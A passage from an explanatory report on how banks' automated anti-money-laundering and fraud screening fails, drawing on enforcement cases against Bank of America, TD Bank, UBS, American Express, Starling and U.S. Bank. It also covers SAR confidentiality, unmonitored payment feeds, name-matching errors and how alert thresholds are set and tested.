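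She also can't find out whether the bank reported her, because the law keeps a SAR secret from the person it concerns. This secrecy matters because a warning could help a suspect escape, discourage banks from reporting and even endanger the employees who file. But it also prevents her from correcting any mistake in a report about her.

Many banks seem to have interpreted the rule as a reason to explain nothing. When regulators asked in 2025 how to reduce payment fraud, respondents wanted to know what a bank could say to a customer whose account it was investigating. The answer came in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN and four other agencies issued on September 2. Besides asking about a transaction's purpose, a bank may:

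- discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that worry it;
- tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity;
- announce that it intends to close the account, and describe any steps the customer could take.

A customer may guess from these facts that the bank has filed a SAR. The agencies accept this, because sharing the facts alone does not count as revealing the report. A bank could therefore tell the grocer that her cash deposits are the problem, which would give her a chance to explain them. But the statement creates no new duties, so a bank may still send her a one-line letter instead.

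### The unemployment-card filter

The damage an automated false alarm can do is unusually well documented in a pandemic-era case at Bank of America. The bank's software judged customers' claims that thieves had taken their money. This was fraud screening, not AML, and the software did not decide whether to file SARs.

Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid cards. In 2020, millions of people lost their jobs and many criminals targeted the benefit programs. Some stole from genuine cardholders, while others got cards through false applications and then falsely reported thefts, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*. The bank had to distinguish real victims from false claimants. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, it had ten business days to investigate a claim, or longer if it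 credited the customer in the meantime. If it refused to pay, it had to prove that the customer had authorized the withdrawal.

Until September 2020, investigators might compare the place of a withdrawal with the customer's home, look at camera footage from the cash machine or call the customer. On September 28, the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter for any claim that met one of three indicators, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). The software denied those claims and, for most of the next six months, the bank froze the accounts. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, "which given the volume, is unmanageable."

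One of the three indicators covered withdrawals that needed a PIN. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) explains that any claim of theft from a cash machine triggered it. The false-positive rate among honest customers who reported this kind of theft was therefore 100%. Like the bank in Takáts's model that reports every transfer, the indicator flagged every claimant, honest or not, so it could not help identify the criminals.

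Candace Koole's card failed at a grocery checkout on December 30, 2020. Someone had withdrawn $8,760 from her account at cash machines over nine days. The bank froze her account the day she reported the theft, and its letter refusing to repay her was dated one business day later. For 77 days she could not use the benefits in the account or receive new ones, and the bank kept her card blocked until April 5. It returned the money the next day, 96 days after her claim and five days after the customers suing the bank filed a joint complaint.

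The bank also ran the filter over claims it had already investigated and paid, and reversed more than 11,000 credits in California. One belonged to Kuang Ting Chong, who had received a letter saying his $1,000 refund was permanent. The reversal left his balance below zero, and the bank used his later benefits to cover the gap.

Customers could ask for reconsideration, but to get a California account unfrozen, they generally had to verify their identity with the state's unemployment agency. In August 2020 that agency was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. Some customers lost their homes or cars while they waited. The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly denied about 188,000 claims nationwide based solely on the filter's results.

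In March 2021, the bank replaced freezes with blocks that customers could remove by proving their identity to the bank itself. It stopped using the filter that June, when the federal court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering the filter's results. On July 14, 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. Both ordered compensation. The CFPB also prohibited the bank from denying claims or freezing accounts on these cards solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

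Bank of America says it was dealing with "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history." California's auditor had estimated nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. The bank asked the court to dismiss the customers' lawsuit, arguing that it has since repaid them in full and that the group suing it includes criminals who nobody can separate from the victims, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. The bank's difficulty was real, but the law already accounted for it by putting the burden of proof on the bank. On August 18, 2026, the judge sent most of the customers' claims to trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud claims* (2026). The group includes more than 100,000 Californians, and a jury may consider punitive damages.

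The cardholders had protections that the subject of a SAR lacks. They knew the bank had rejected their claims, they had a legal right to an investigation, and they could use the bank's own records in court to show what the software had done. An equally crude filter in an AML department could do similar damage for longer before anyone outside the bank understood the cause.

### Unequal effects and "debanking"

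The bank used its filter only on benefit cards, so the filter's errors affected people who depended on those payments. Customers with outside help had a better chance of getting the errors fixed. Until March 2021, the bank let California customers avoid the state agency only if they complained of hardship through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, and the complaint reached the bank's executives.

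AML software can also burden some groups more than others without using any data on religion or ethnicity. Cash rules affect people who are paid in cash, and name matching affects people whose names resemble those on a sanctions list. An average can conceal the difference. Suppose that software flags 2% of a bank's honest customers overall, but 6% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of them and 1% of the rest. Honest customers in that group are six times as likely to be flagged as the others, even if laundering is equally rare in both groups. The bank would have to count its alerts by group to find this out. A customer who suspects discrimination can't make this comparison, because she sees only her own account.

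In the United States, the political argument has centered on "debanking," the refusal or closure of accounts for reasons other than the customer's conduct. An executive order of August 2025 condemned restrictions based on political or religious beliefs or lawful business activity. It directed regulators to find the banks responsible, penalize them and refer some cases to the attorney general, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). In June 2026, news outlets reported that federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest banks for the names of customers they had allegedly debanked and the reasons for closing the accounts. Three banking regulators adopted rules that year against pressing banks to drop customers because of their views, or solely because a lawful but politically disfavored business might harm a bank's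 reputation.

None of these measures shows how often banks close accounts for political reasons. The question is harder to settle in public because SARs are confidential. A bank that closed an account after filing several reports can't cite them to defend itself, and the customer can reasonably suspect a different reason.

Banks argue that the law gives them strong reasons to avoid risk. In June 2026, EagleBank agreed to pay about $9.7 million in a case where senior executives had overruled compliance staff who wanted to close the accounts of favored clients running a check fraud. FinCEN imposed a then-record $80 million penalty on one securities broker in March and a $125 million penalty on another in August, Morrison Foerster reported. A small grocery that handles a lot of cash may earn a bank a few hundred dollars a year. If reviewing alerts on the grocery's account costs more than that,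 and a mistake could cost millions, closing the account is a sensible business decision even if nobody at the bank thinks the owner is a criminal.

The campaign against debanking penalizes excessive caution, somewhat as Takáts's reporting fee would, but it applies only to account closures made for certain reasons, not to reports. A bank can still drop the grocer because her account is expensive to monitor. FinCEN's proposal to reserve most enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures would reduce the pressure to over-report more directly. Until that happens, a bank that fears punishment both for keeping a customer and for dropping her can protect itself cheaply by keeping her account open and filing another SAR.

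## Transactions and customers that automated systems never screened

A bank that files too many reports can still miss whole categories of payments and customers because it never runs them through its screening software. Most of what outsiders know about these gaps comes from enforcement orders, in which a regulator or prosecutor sets out what a firm did wrong and penalizes it. Such orders are common. In October 2026, the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million and American Express $350 million, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026).

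### What an enforcement order can prove

An order is good evidence of how one firm failed. Investigators can demand internal emails, budgets and software settings that no outside researcher would get, and the firm often accepts what they find. TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, admitted everything in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as part of an October 2024 plea agreement. UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, admitted the facts in its August 2026 settlement with FinCEN. The British bank Starling said in a press release that it "fully accepts" its regulator's findings (Starling Bank, 2024).

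Even within one case, some facts are better established than others. TD neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's parallel order that go beyond the plea agreement. UBS admitted "willful" violations, but in civil enforcement that word includes reckless disregard, so FinCEN did not have to show that anyone meant to break the law.

Enforcement orders are poor evidence of how common these failures are, because they cover only firms whose failures somebody noticed. A bank whose software works has no order, and neither does a bank whose software leaves out half its payments without anyone noticing. Ten orders against ten banks would be consistent with gaps at only those ten banks or at every bank in the industry.

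Enforcement orders also cannot show that software screens worse than people, because they don't compare the bank with a similar one whose staff read the payments by hand. The large dollar figures in these orders measure activity that a firm did not monitor properly, and most of it was probably lawful.

### The payments TD Bank left out

TD is the tenth largest bank in the United States, with more than 10 million customers there. From about 2011, its monitoring software did not cover domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the electronic network that carries payroll deposits and many bills. It also left out most checks, transfers between TD accounts and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which were 92% of all transactions by number and 74% by value.

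These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000, so the bank was at least monitoring the larger payments. But since 2008 it had not systematically reviewed which payments it excluded, and those payments were a mixture of lower and higher risks.

TD's staff knew about this gap. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for ACH payments to "medium," largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Employees proposed new rules to monitor these payments, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and check monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success.

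New products widened the gap. In April 2017 TD began to offer Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and personal customers went on to move more than $75 billion through it. The bank put no Zelle payments through its monitoring software until March 2020. That August it added them to two existing rules for wire transfers, which produced an alert when a customer deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. But a personal customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so a launderer using only Zelle would have had to move over 90% of that limit within five days to trigger the transfer rule. In July 2021, TD executives nevertheless told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

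TD had also switched off several rules for large cash activity in business accounts around 2011, planning to recalibrate and restore them, but it left them off until late 2022. During that time, Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, mostly by depositing cash in other people's accounts and withdrawing it as official checks and wires. On one day in July 2020, he made cash transactions of $372,000 at a midtown Manhattan branch and $290,000 at another branch. He later said he had tried many banks and TD's policies were by far the most permissive.

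The bank's employees, as well as its software, failed to stop Sze. He gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. One store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The executive in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance received regular reports in 2020 that singled out his network's purchases of official checks. She said she did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient.

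According to FinCEN, a Ponzi scheme also moved money through checks that TD didn't monitor. The bank processed more than 3,000 transactions for the scheme between 2018 and 2023, worth over $300 million, and nearly half involved checks. TD began to report the scheme only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and at first it reported about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024, when investigators were already examining the bank, it filed a report covering about 98%. This is one of the allegations that TD neither admits nor denies.

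### Wires that UBS's new system did not receive

At UBS Financial Services, the gap remained despite an attempt to fix it. In December 2018, FinCEN fined the firm $14.5 million, partly because its software did not capture who was sending and receiving foreign-currency wires, or which countries they were in. UBS had told FinCEN that a new system would solve the problem by mid-2019. Within weeks of the fine, senior executives knew they would miss that date, but they did not tell FinCEN. The new system did not start until March 2021.

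Until then, the firm monitored the wires in its commodities accounts with a report that staff compiled by hand. At most once a quarter, they went through a dozen steps, queried four systems and pasted the results into Excel. In one run, nearly half of the records lacked a valid account number. An error in the spreadsheet's code undercounted the value of the wires for about two years, so hundreds of transactions that should have produced alerts did not.

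UBS had no such report for its ordinary brokerage accounts, where the old software could examine only the dollar side of each conversion. Wires from those accounts sometimes got into the commodities report by accident. Investigators closed the resulting alerts as "generated in error," and the firm never checked whether anything else was monitoring those wires.

The new system had better rules, including rules for high-risk countries and for customers who departed from their expected behavior. But UBS had connected it to a partial feed of the day's wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. The payments team changed the label on some wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD," which kept them from reaching the software. Other wires arrived without details of the other party, because UBS stored those details separately and its method of matching them to the wires could fail if the exchange rate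 had been rounded. The firm first tried to measure the problem in early 2022, using one month of data, and found that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires were missing and roughly another 12% lacked some information about the other party.

UBS tested the quality of the data before launching the new system and then produced monthly reports on the model's performance, but none of the reports identified a problem. According to FinCEN, this was because no department was responsible for tracing the wire data all the way back to its source. The firm also had no exception queue, a list of items that the software could not process, which would have alerted staff to some of the failures.

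UBS began to understand the problem around May 2022, after FinCEN and two other regulators had asked whether the new system was monitoring these wires. Between January 2019 and June 2023, the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires, worth over $10.5 billion, under the old and new systems combined.

A bank can recover missing transactions and still examine them poorly. When UBS reviewed the wires that the spreadsheet error had hidden, its investigators filed no SARs. One of the customers was under investigation for money laundering, and a UBS affiliate had already decided to drop that customer because of bad press. FinCEN found that the investigator had not meaningfully analyzed the transactions in light of that news.

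### The main business at American Express

A bank can also overlook a risk before it writes any rules. It normally decides what to monitor using a risk assessment, which describes where criminals are most likely to abuse its products. American Express National Bank is mostly a card business, but its assessment focused on a fairly small range of deposit accounts and too little on credit and charge cards, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). The OCC found that the bank did not promptly or fully identify and report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise transfers of money as payments for goods.

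The activity ran from about June 2014 to May 2025, according to a detailed discussion of the orders on the Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds*. The $13 billion includes suspicious card charges and their repayments, so some money may be counted twice. The figure is also a total of suspected activity rather than proven criminal proceeds.

American Express filed reports on some of this activity over the years, so some people there must have known part of the story. In some cases the money passed through accounts linked to bank insiders, though that doesn't establish that each of them knew what it was for. The bank's auditors might have challenged the risk assessment, but the OCC found that their testing was also badly scoped for the bank's risks, which delayed the discovery of the problems. By 2024, ten years after the suspect activity began, the firm was compiling an investigative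 record. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) announced its own action against the parent company on October 8, 2026, the same day the OCC announced its action.

Unlike UBS, American Express needed more than a complete feed of transaction data into its monitoring software. It also needed rules suited to detecting laundering through cards, and staff who could recognize it. The OCC found that some of the bank's compliance staff lacked that expertise.

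### Thirty-nine names at Starling

Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. UK banks are expected to screen customers against the Consolidated List, the government's list of people and organizations under financial sanctions. From July 2017 to January 2023, Starling's software compared its individual customers only with people on the list who had UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 of 3,088 names, or a little over 1%, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). In that decision, the regulator fined Starling £29 million for the screening failure and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

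Starling's compliance department discovered the fault in January 2023, when it reviewed the whole screening process. It found that the software had produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers since the start of July. Nobody had noticed this for seven months because the bank kept no figures on the number of sanctions alerts or how it was changing. The bank also had no record of ever having tested the settings.

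The FCA had raised the issue almost two years earlier. In March 2021, it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, although its own policy committed it to much broader screening. Starling then accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities knowing. The 2023 review described the same restriction as a misconfiguration. It is therefore hard to say whether the narrow screening was a mistake, a choice, or a mistake that Starling later chose to accept.

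After Starling corrected the setting, it rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts. The FCA mentions at least one sanctioned person who had opened an account. This suggests the gap let through very few sanctioned customers.

### Names with a different spelling

Sanctions screening can also fail when the customer and the full list are both in the system. In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions against Russia opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, with a genuine British passport. Compared with the sanctions list, the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. Such variations are common when people write Russian names in English, but the sanctions software did not match the passport name to the list, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026)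 by OFSI, the UK's sanctions office.

The bank's separate check for politically exposed persons, meaning people with prominent public roles and those close to them, used a commercial list that included the passport's spelling of the name. It raised an alert the next day. A reviewer examined the alert 13 days later and found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The account stayed open for four more days and received £75,000 in that time, nearly all the money ever paid into it.

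In February 2015 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added a Slovenian software company called "SIS d.o.o." to its sanctions list ("d.o.o." is the local equivalent of "Ltd."). Apple, which sold the company's apps, had it on file as "SIS DOO," and its screening tool did not match the two names because their capitalization and punctuation differed. Apple failed to identify the company for more than two years, even though the address in its records was the one OFAC had published. OFAC had also listed the company's owner, but his name was in an "account administrator" field that Apple did not screen, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Banks have to solve the same matching problem when they screen customers.

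### Why a missing feed looks like an absence of crime

Monitoring software produces no alerts if payment records never reach it, or if they all arrive and none matches a rule. A manager who sees only the number of alerts can't tell which happened.

A partial gap is even harder to notice. Suppose that in the earlier example of a bank with 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 launderers, the software never receives the records of 30% of accounts, honest and criminal alike.

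| | All accounts reach the software | 30% of accounts are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20,780 | 14,546 |
| Alerts on launderers | 800 | 560 |
| False-alarm share | 96% | 96% |
| Launderers missed | 200 | 440 |
| Recall across the whole bank | 80% | 56% |

The bank misses more than twice as many launderers, but the share of false alarms stays the same. Only someone expecting 20,780 alerts would notice that 14,546 is too few. If the fault has existed since the system started, as seems to have been the case with UBS's partial feed, nobody has seen the higher number. If it develops later, the number of alerts falls, and busy investigators may welcome the drop.

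Below-threshold testing won't find the missing accounts, because it samples only records that the software already has. The bank has to check the software against something outside it. Each evening, it could compare the number of wires in its payment system with the number that reached the monitoring system, which would have exposed the 5% of wires that UBS was losing. It could also add an invented customer with a listed person's name and see whether an alert appears. At Starling, that test would have failed for 3,049 of the 3,088 listed names.

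Customers will not point out the gap either. Unlike Bank of America's cardholders, who had good reason to complain about its fraud filter, launderers have no reason to complain that nobody examines their payments.

Even when staff know about a gap, it is hard for them to show that it matters. TD's employees could not list the suspicious Zelle payments the bank had missed, because that would have required the monitoring they were asking for. In late 2021 their superiors put the Zelle project on hold because it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need," a standard that is harder to meet when a bank does not monitor the payments that could expose the risk.

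### Whether automation was to blame

These failures can be blamed on budgets and management, since the software did what people had set it up to do. The evidence for this is very strong at TD. The bank expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm." It spent less on its American AML program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. FinCEN alleges that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers, which, if true, also makes it a poor guide to what other banks do. Once the bank was under regulatory scrutiny, it nearly doubled its AML staff in six months. TD had refused to connect payments to the software it had, so better software would not have helped.

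This explanation fits UBS less well. UBS had also delayed and under-resourced its monitoring, but it did install a new system, test it and review its performance every month, and the wires still went missing. The lack of anyone responsible for the data can be called a management failure, but by that standard automation could never be to blame for anything, because a manager could in principle have caught almost any software fault.

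A more useful comparison is with screening done by people under the same managers. The orders give only a few examples, and they don't favor people. UBS's manually prepared report was late, incomplete and wrong. TD's branch staff noticed Sze without help from software, and one manager told his superiors that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. Sze's network still kept using the bank until February 2021. At Bank of Scotland, a second automated check caught the customer the first had missed, but a person then let the customer through.

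American Express had a similar case in 2018. Its software correctly flagged an account after OFAC put one of the cardholders on its sanctions list, but an analyst closed the alert, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). A different analyst recognized the match that June. The bank paid $430,500 to settle 214 apparent violations, which OFAC (2022) attributed partly to human error.

Automation lets a single mistake affect many more screenings. A hundred clerks checking customers against a paper list would make many errors, but they would be unlikely to all skip the same 3,049 names for five and a half years. Because their errors would differ, one clerk might catch a customer another had missed at the next review. Starling's software repeated the same omission every time it screened a customer.

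The same uniformity makes a fault easier to correct once somebody finds it. Starling changed the setting 11 days after discovering the problem and finished rescreening its 3.5 million customers two weeks later. Clerks with a paper list could not have rescreened that many people so quickly, though Starling's staff still had to read the 48,000 alerts.

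## Alert thresholds and the limits of staff time

A payment that reaches the monitoring software can still go unexamined if the bank sets its alert thresholds too high. Every alert takes up an employee's time, so a lower threshold means more staff or a longer queue. In principle, a bank decides how much risk justifies a review and then hires enough people to do the reviews. Some banks have instead estimated how many alerts their existing investigators could clear and set the software to produce about that many.

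### How a bank chooses a threshold

Suppose software gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 every month. To set a threshold by risk, the bank investigates samples of accounts at different scores. It might find that 10% of accounts scoring in the 80s deserve a report, 4% of those in the 70s, 1% of those in the 60s and almost none below that. It could then decide to review every account that scores 60 or more. The number of alerts would vary from month to month, and the bank would have to have enough AML staff to review them.

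Regulators expect banks to work in this order. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) accused U.S. Bank of doing the reverse. It cites the federal examiners' manual, under which a bank must match its compliance staff's resources to its risks.

A bank that sets the threshold by capacity bases it on how many alerts its staff can review. If ten investigators can each clear 100 alerts a month, the software flags the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores. In January, the thousandth account scores 62. In February, a new fraud scheme pushes another 300 accounts above that score, and the thousandth account now scores 68. A customer who behaves the same way in both months and scores 65 each time triggers an alert in January but not in February. When crime rises, a customer has to look more suspicious before anyone reviews him. The software also produces exactly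 1,000 alerts every month, so a manager who watches that number will see no sign of the new scheme.

A bank can also leave the threshold alone and let alerts pile up. If 1,100 arrive each month and staff clear 1,000, after two years 2,400 are waiting, and a new alert takes about ten weeks to reach an investigator. The 30-day period for filing a SAR generally starts only after that. According to *FinCEN Imposes Record Penalty on Broker-Dealer* (Caballero, Connor and colleagues, 2026), the securities broker that FinCEN fined $80 million in March 2026 had years of surveillance reports that nobody had reviewed. The firm also allegedly backdated nearly 400 documents when regulators asked questions.

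An auditor can at least count a backlog. If the bank raises the alert threshold instead, the queue gets shorter and the department looks more efficient, but the same customers go unexamined.

### Testing below the threshold

In below-threshold testing, the bank works out which extra alerts a slightly lower threshold would have produced and has investigators review a random sample of them as if they were real.

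Suppose that the band just under the threshold holds 40,000 alerts a year. Investigators review 200 of them and find 6 that the bank should have reported. That is 3% of the sample, and 3% of 40,000 is 1,200 missed reports a year. Another sample of 200 might have contained 3 or 10, so the bank also needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate *p* that could plausibly have produced a sample rate of 3%:

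> |0.03 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 200)

The rates that satisfy this run from 1.38% to 6.39%, so the 95% range for missed reports is roughly 550 to 2,560 a year. A sample of 2,000 with the same 3% rate would narrow the range to between about 940 and 1,540, but would take ten times as much work. The bank probably doesn't need the extra precision, because even 550 missed reports a year is a lot.

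A small sample that finds nothing does not prove that a bank's threshold is safe. If none of the 200 alerts had deserved a report, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 600 missed reports a year.

The test also doesn't determine where the bank should set the threshold. If a review costs $50, reviewing the whole band would cost $2 million a year, or about $1,700 per SAR. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent more than twice that, $3,750 per SAR, on their programs as a whole, so by the industry's standard the band is worth reviewing. But the $2 million would come out of the compliance department's budget, and the bank would earn nothing from it.

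The six cases also reflect only the investigators' opinions. Investigators who know that an alert came from below the threshold may expect to find nothing and look less carefully. A bank can avoid this by mixing the sample into the ordinary queue without telling the investigators.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank tested activity below its alert thresholds from 2007 to 2012 and stopped because the tests kept showing that it was missing suspicious activity, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). It was the fifth largest bank in the country at the time of the case.

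From 2004 the bank monitored transactions with a commercial product called SearchSpace. One of its tools scored how unusual each customer's activity was and produced alerts on the customers with the highest total scores. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York alleged that the vendor had recommended setting this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and that the bank kept it that way until 2013. The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called queries, and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most.

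Another setting prevented the queries from flagging an account again for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious the account's activity became and even if the alert had led to a SAR. In 2013, a review of just three queries found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Human resources and compliance staff complained that the bank paid investigators below the market rate and that competitors were hiring them away. In December 2009, the head of the AML program warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin." He also wrote that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should review more alerts because of the test results.

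In November 2011, the AML staff calculated that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank ended the tests the following April and kept the caps until 2014.

A 50% yield is far above the 2 to 10% of ordinary alerts that Redhead's interviewees thought lead to a report. The tests sampled only alerts immediately below the limits, so the 50% figure doesn't necessarily apply to everything the bank suppressed. Later reviews found lower rates. Around 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that the queries had flagged but the caps had excluded, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). If the consultant picked the accounts at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 28 to 50%.

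The bank then reviewed old transactions to find what it should have reported. These lookbacks produced more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late SARs, which covered more than $700 million in transactions. That is about nine SARs per hundred alerts, near the top of the range for alerts that banks normally review. The figures include cases that the bank missed for other reasons, such as money transfers it never ran through its software. The lookbacks covered only six-month periods, so the bank must have missed many more cases.

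The bank's officers understood the risk of the caps and took steps to avoid disclosing them to the OCC, which had warned the bank several times against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the program's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed every mention of them. That year, the new head of the AML program wrote that the bank was using "smoke and mirrors" on its regulator.

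FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty, and the bank's parent company admitted willful violations and agreed to forfeit $528 million. A hundred more investigators at $100,000 a year each would have cost $50 million over five years, less than a tenth of the forfeiture. The caps were therefore a bad deal for shareholders, although the executives who kept them presumably didn't expect to be caught. FinCEN later fined one of those executives $450,000.

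### Merrill Lynch and the 20-point score

Eight years later, a similar case involved a score instead of a cap. Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, relied on its parent's monitoring, including software called Event Processor. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), issued on June 29 by the SEC, which regulates American brokers, explains how it worked.

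Event Processor collected alerts from other monitoring systems and referrals from employees. It combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score, which could rise as more alerts arrived. A group became a case for an investigator once its score reached 20 points. If that hadn't happened after 13 months, the software "retired" the group's oldest alerts without anyone investigating them. An employee's referral about a customer who seemed suspicious could therefore expire unread because its group never reached 20 points.

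Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the 20-point threshold and estimated the yield, or the share that would lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). From at least April 2020, these tests showed high yields in certain groups below the threshold, sometimes higher than in groups the firms were investigating. The firms did not change the threshold until December 2023.

A shortage of staff can explain why a firm doesn't investigate everything, but it can't fully explain why the firm investigates less productive groups and ignores more productive ones. If 1,000 groups just above the threshold lead to 40 reports and 1,000 below it would lead to 70, the firm could file 30 more reports with about the same amount of work by investigating the second set instead. When lower-scoring groups produce more reports, the score is ranking those groups poorly. Moving the threshold would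 only partly fix this, and the firm would also need to find out why the score was too low. Some of the differences may have been sampling error, but the firm had more than three years to take larger samples.

The SEC found that Merrill failed to report activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars, including cash transactions that looked structured and customers who were already the subjects of SARs. After lowering the threshold, the firms reviewed old groups and filed "numerous" late reports. Merrill paid $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Bank of America responded that its controls against money laundering are strict and that it keeps them under constant review, according to Stempel's *Bank of America's Merrill Lynch fined $7.5m for failing to submit SARs*.

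InvestmentNews's *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) noted that this was Merrill's third penalty since 2017 for failing to file SARs. The previous one, in 2023, also concerned a threshold. For a decade after buying Merrill in 2009, Bank of America applied a $25,000 minimum for reporting suspicious transactions instead of the $5,000 required for brokers, and as a result Merrill failed to file about 1,500 SARs, according to Banking Dive. That mistake was easy to prove because a regulation sets the minimum, but none sets the correct score for Event Processor, so the SEC needed the firm's own tests to show that 20 was too high.

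The SEC reasoned that, because of those tests, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that some of the groups would lead to SARs. This stretches the legal standard a little. The rule covers particular transactions that a firm has reason to suspect, while a sample shows only that some unidentified transactions in a group of thousands are probably suspicious. Merrill settled, so no court ruled on the argument. If the SEC is right, a firm that tests its threshold and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never tested. This might lead some firms to avoid testing, though U.S. Bank's penalty shows that stopping the tests doesn't protect a firm.

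### Bank of America's late reports

On October 13, 2026, the Treasury Department announced penalties of about $1.21 billion against Bank of America. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion of this but credited $750 million to a penalty from the OCC, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. OFAC, the sanctions office, settled for another $11.6 million. The bank admitted to FinCEN that it had willfully broken the law between January 2018 and July 2025.

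The bank had used Event Processor across all its businesses, so the 20-point threshold that Merrill relied on also determined which of the bank's own alerts investigators would see. The SEC's findings cover only Merrill, however, and don't show how much of the parent bank's suspicious activity scored below 20 points.

The amounts at the parent were much larger. The bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of this involved government priorities, including Chinese money laundering networks. The OCC blamed the bank's transaction monitoring system, which failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and caused large numbers of late SARs. Most of those trillions were surely lawful, so the $5 billion is the better measure of the harm.

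Brown (2026) reported in *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations* that officials said Bank of America put revenue first and limited its compliance resources. Akiva reported in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that investigators also found the bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods and relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and warnings from other banks.

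Outside tips are useful to a bank, but they can't replace its own screening, which is most valuable for finding people nobody else has noticed. If detectives ask about a customer and the bank then files a SAR, the report may add details to their case, but they already knew about the suspect. A bank can record what prompted each SAR. If a growing share start with a subpoena or a call from another bank, its alert thresholds may be too high.

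The bank had also calibrated its sanctions screening alerts badly, which let people under sanctions make payments or withdraw money in some of the 475 apparent violations OFAC found. OFAC considered the violations "non-egregious."

Bank of America said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, employed thousands of people to fight financial crime and was "far along" in fixing the problems. The OCC had already ordered the bank to improve its program in December 2024, partly because the bank had failed to correct a problem previously reported to it. The 2026 settlement requires the bank to work with a third party on a lookback, so the number of missed reports will probably rise.

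### Why the firms did not act on the tests

Unlike most of the firms with missing data, U.S. Bank and Merrill had a working test that showed what they were missing. U.S. Bank ignored the results for years and then stopped testing. Merrill and its parent kept testing for more than three and a half years before they moved the threshold.

The two enforcement cases show that a good test isn't enough to make a bank change its threshold. Two cases can't show how often banks ignore their tests, and firms that test and do nothing are probably overrepresented in such orders. Regulators find it easier to build a case when a firm's own files contain the evidence.

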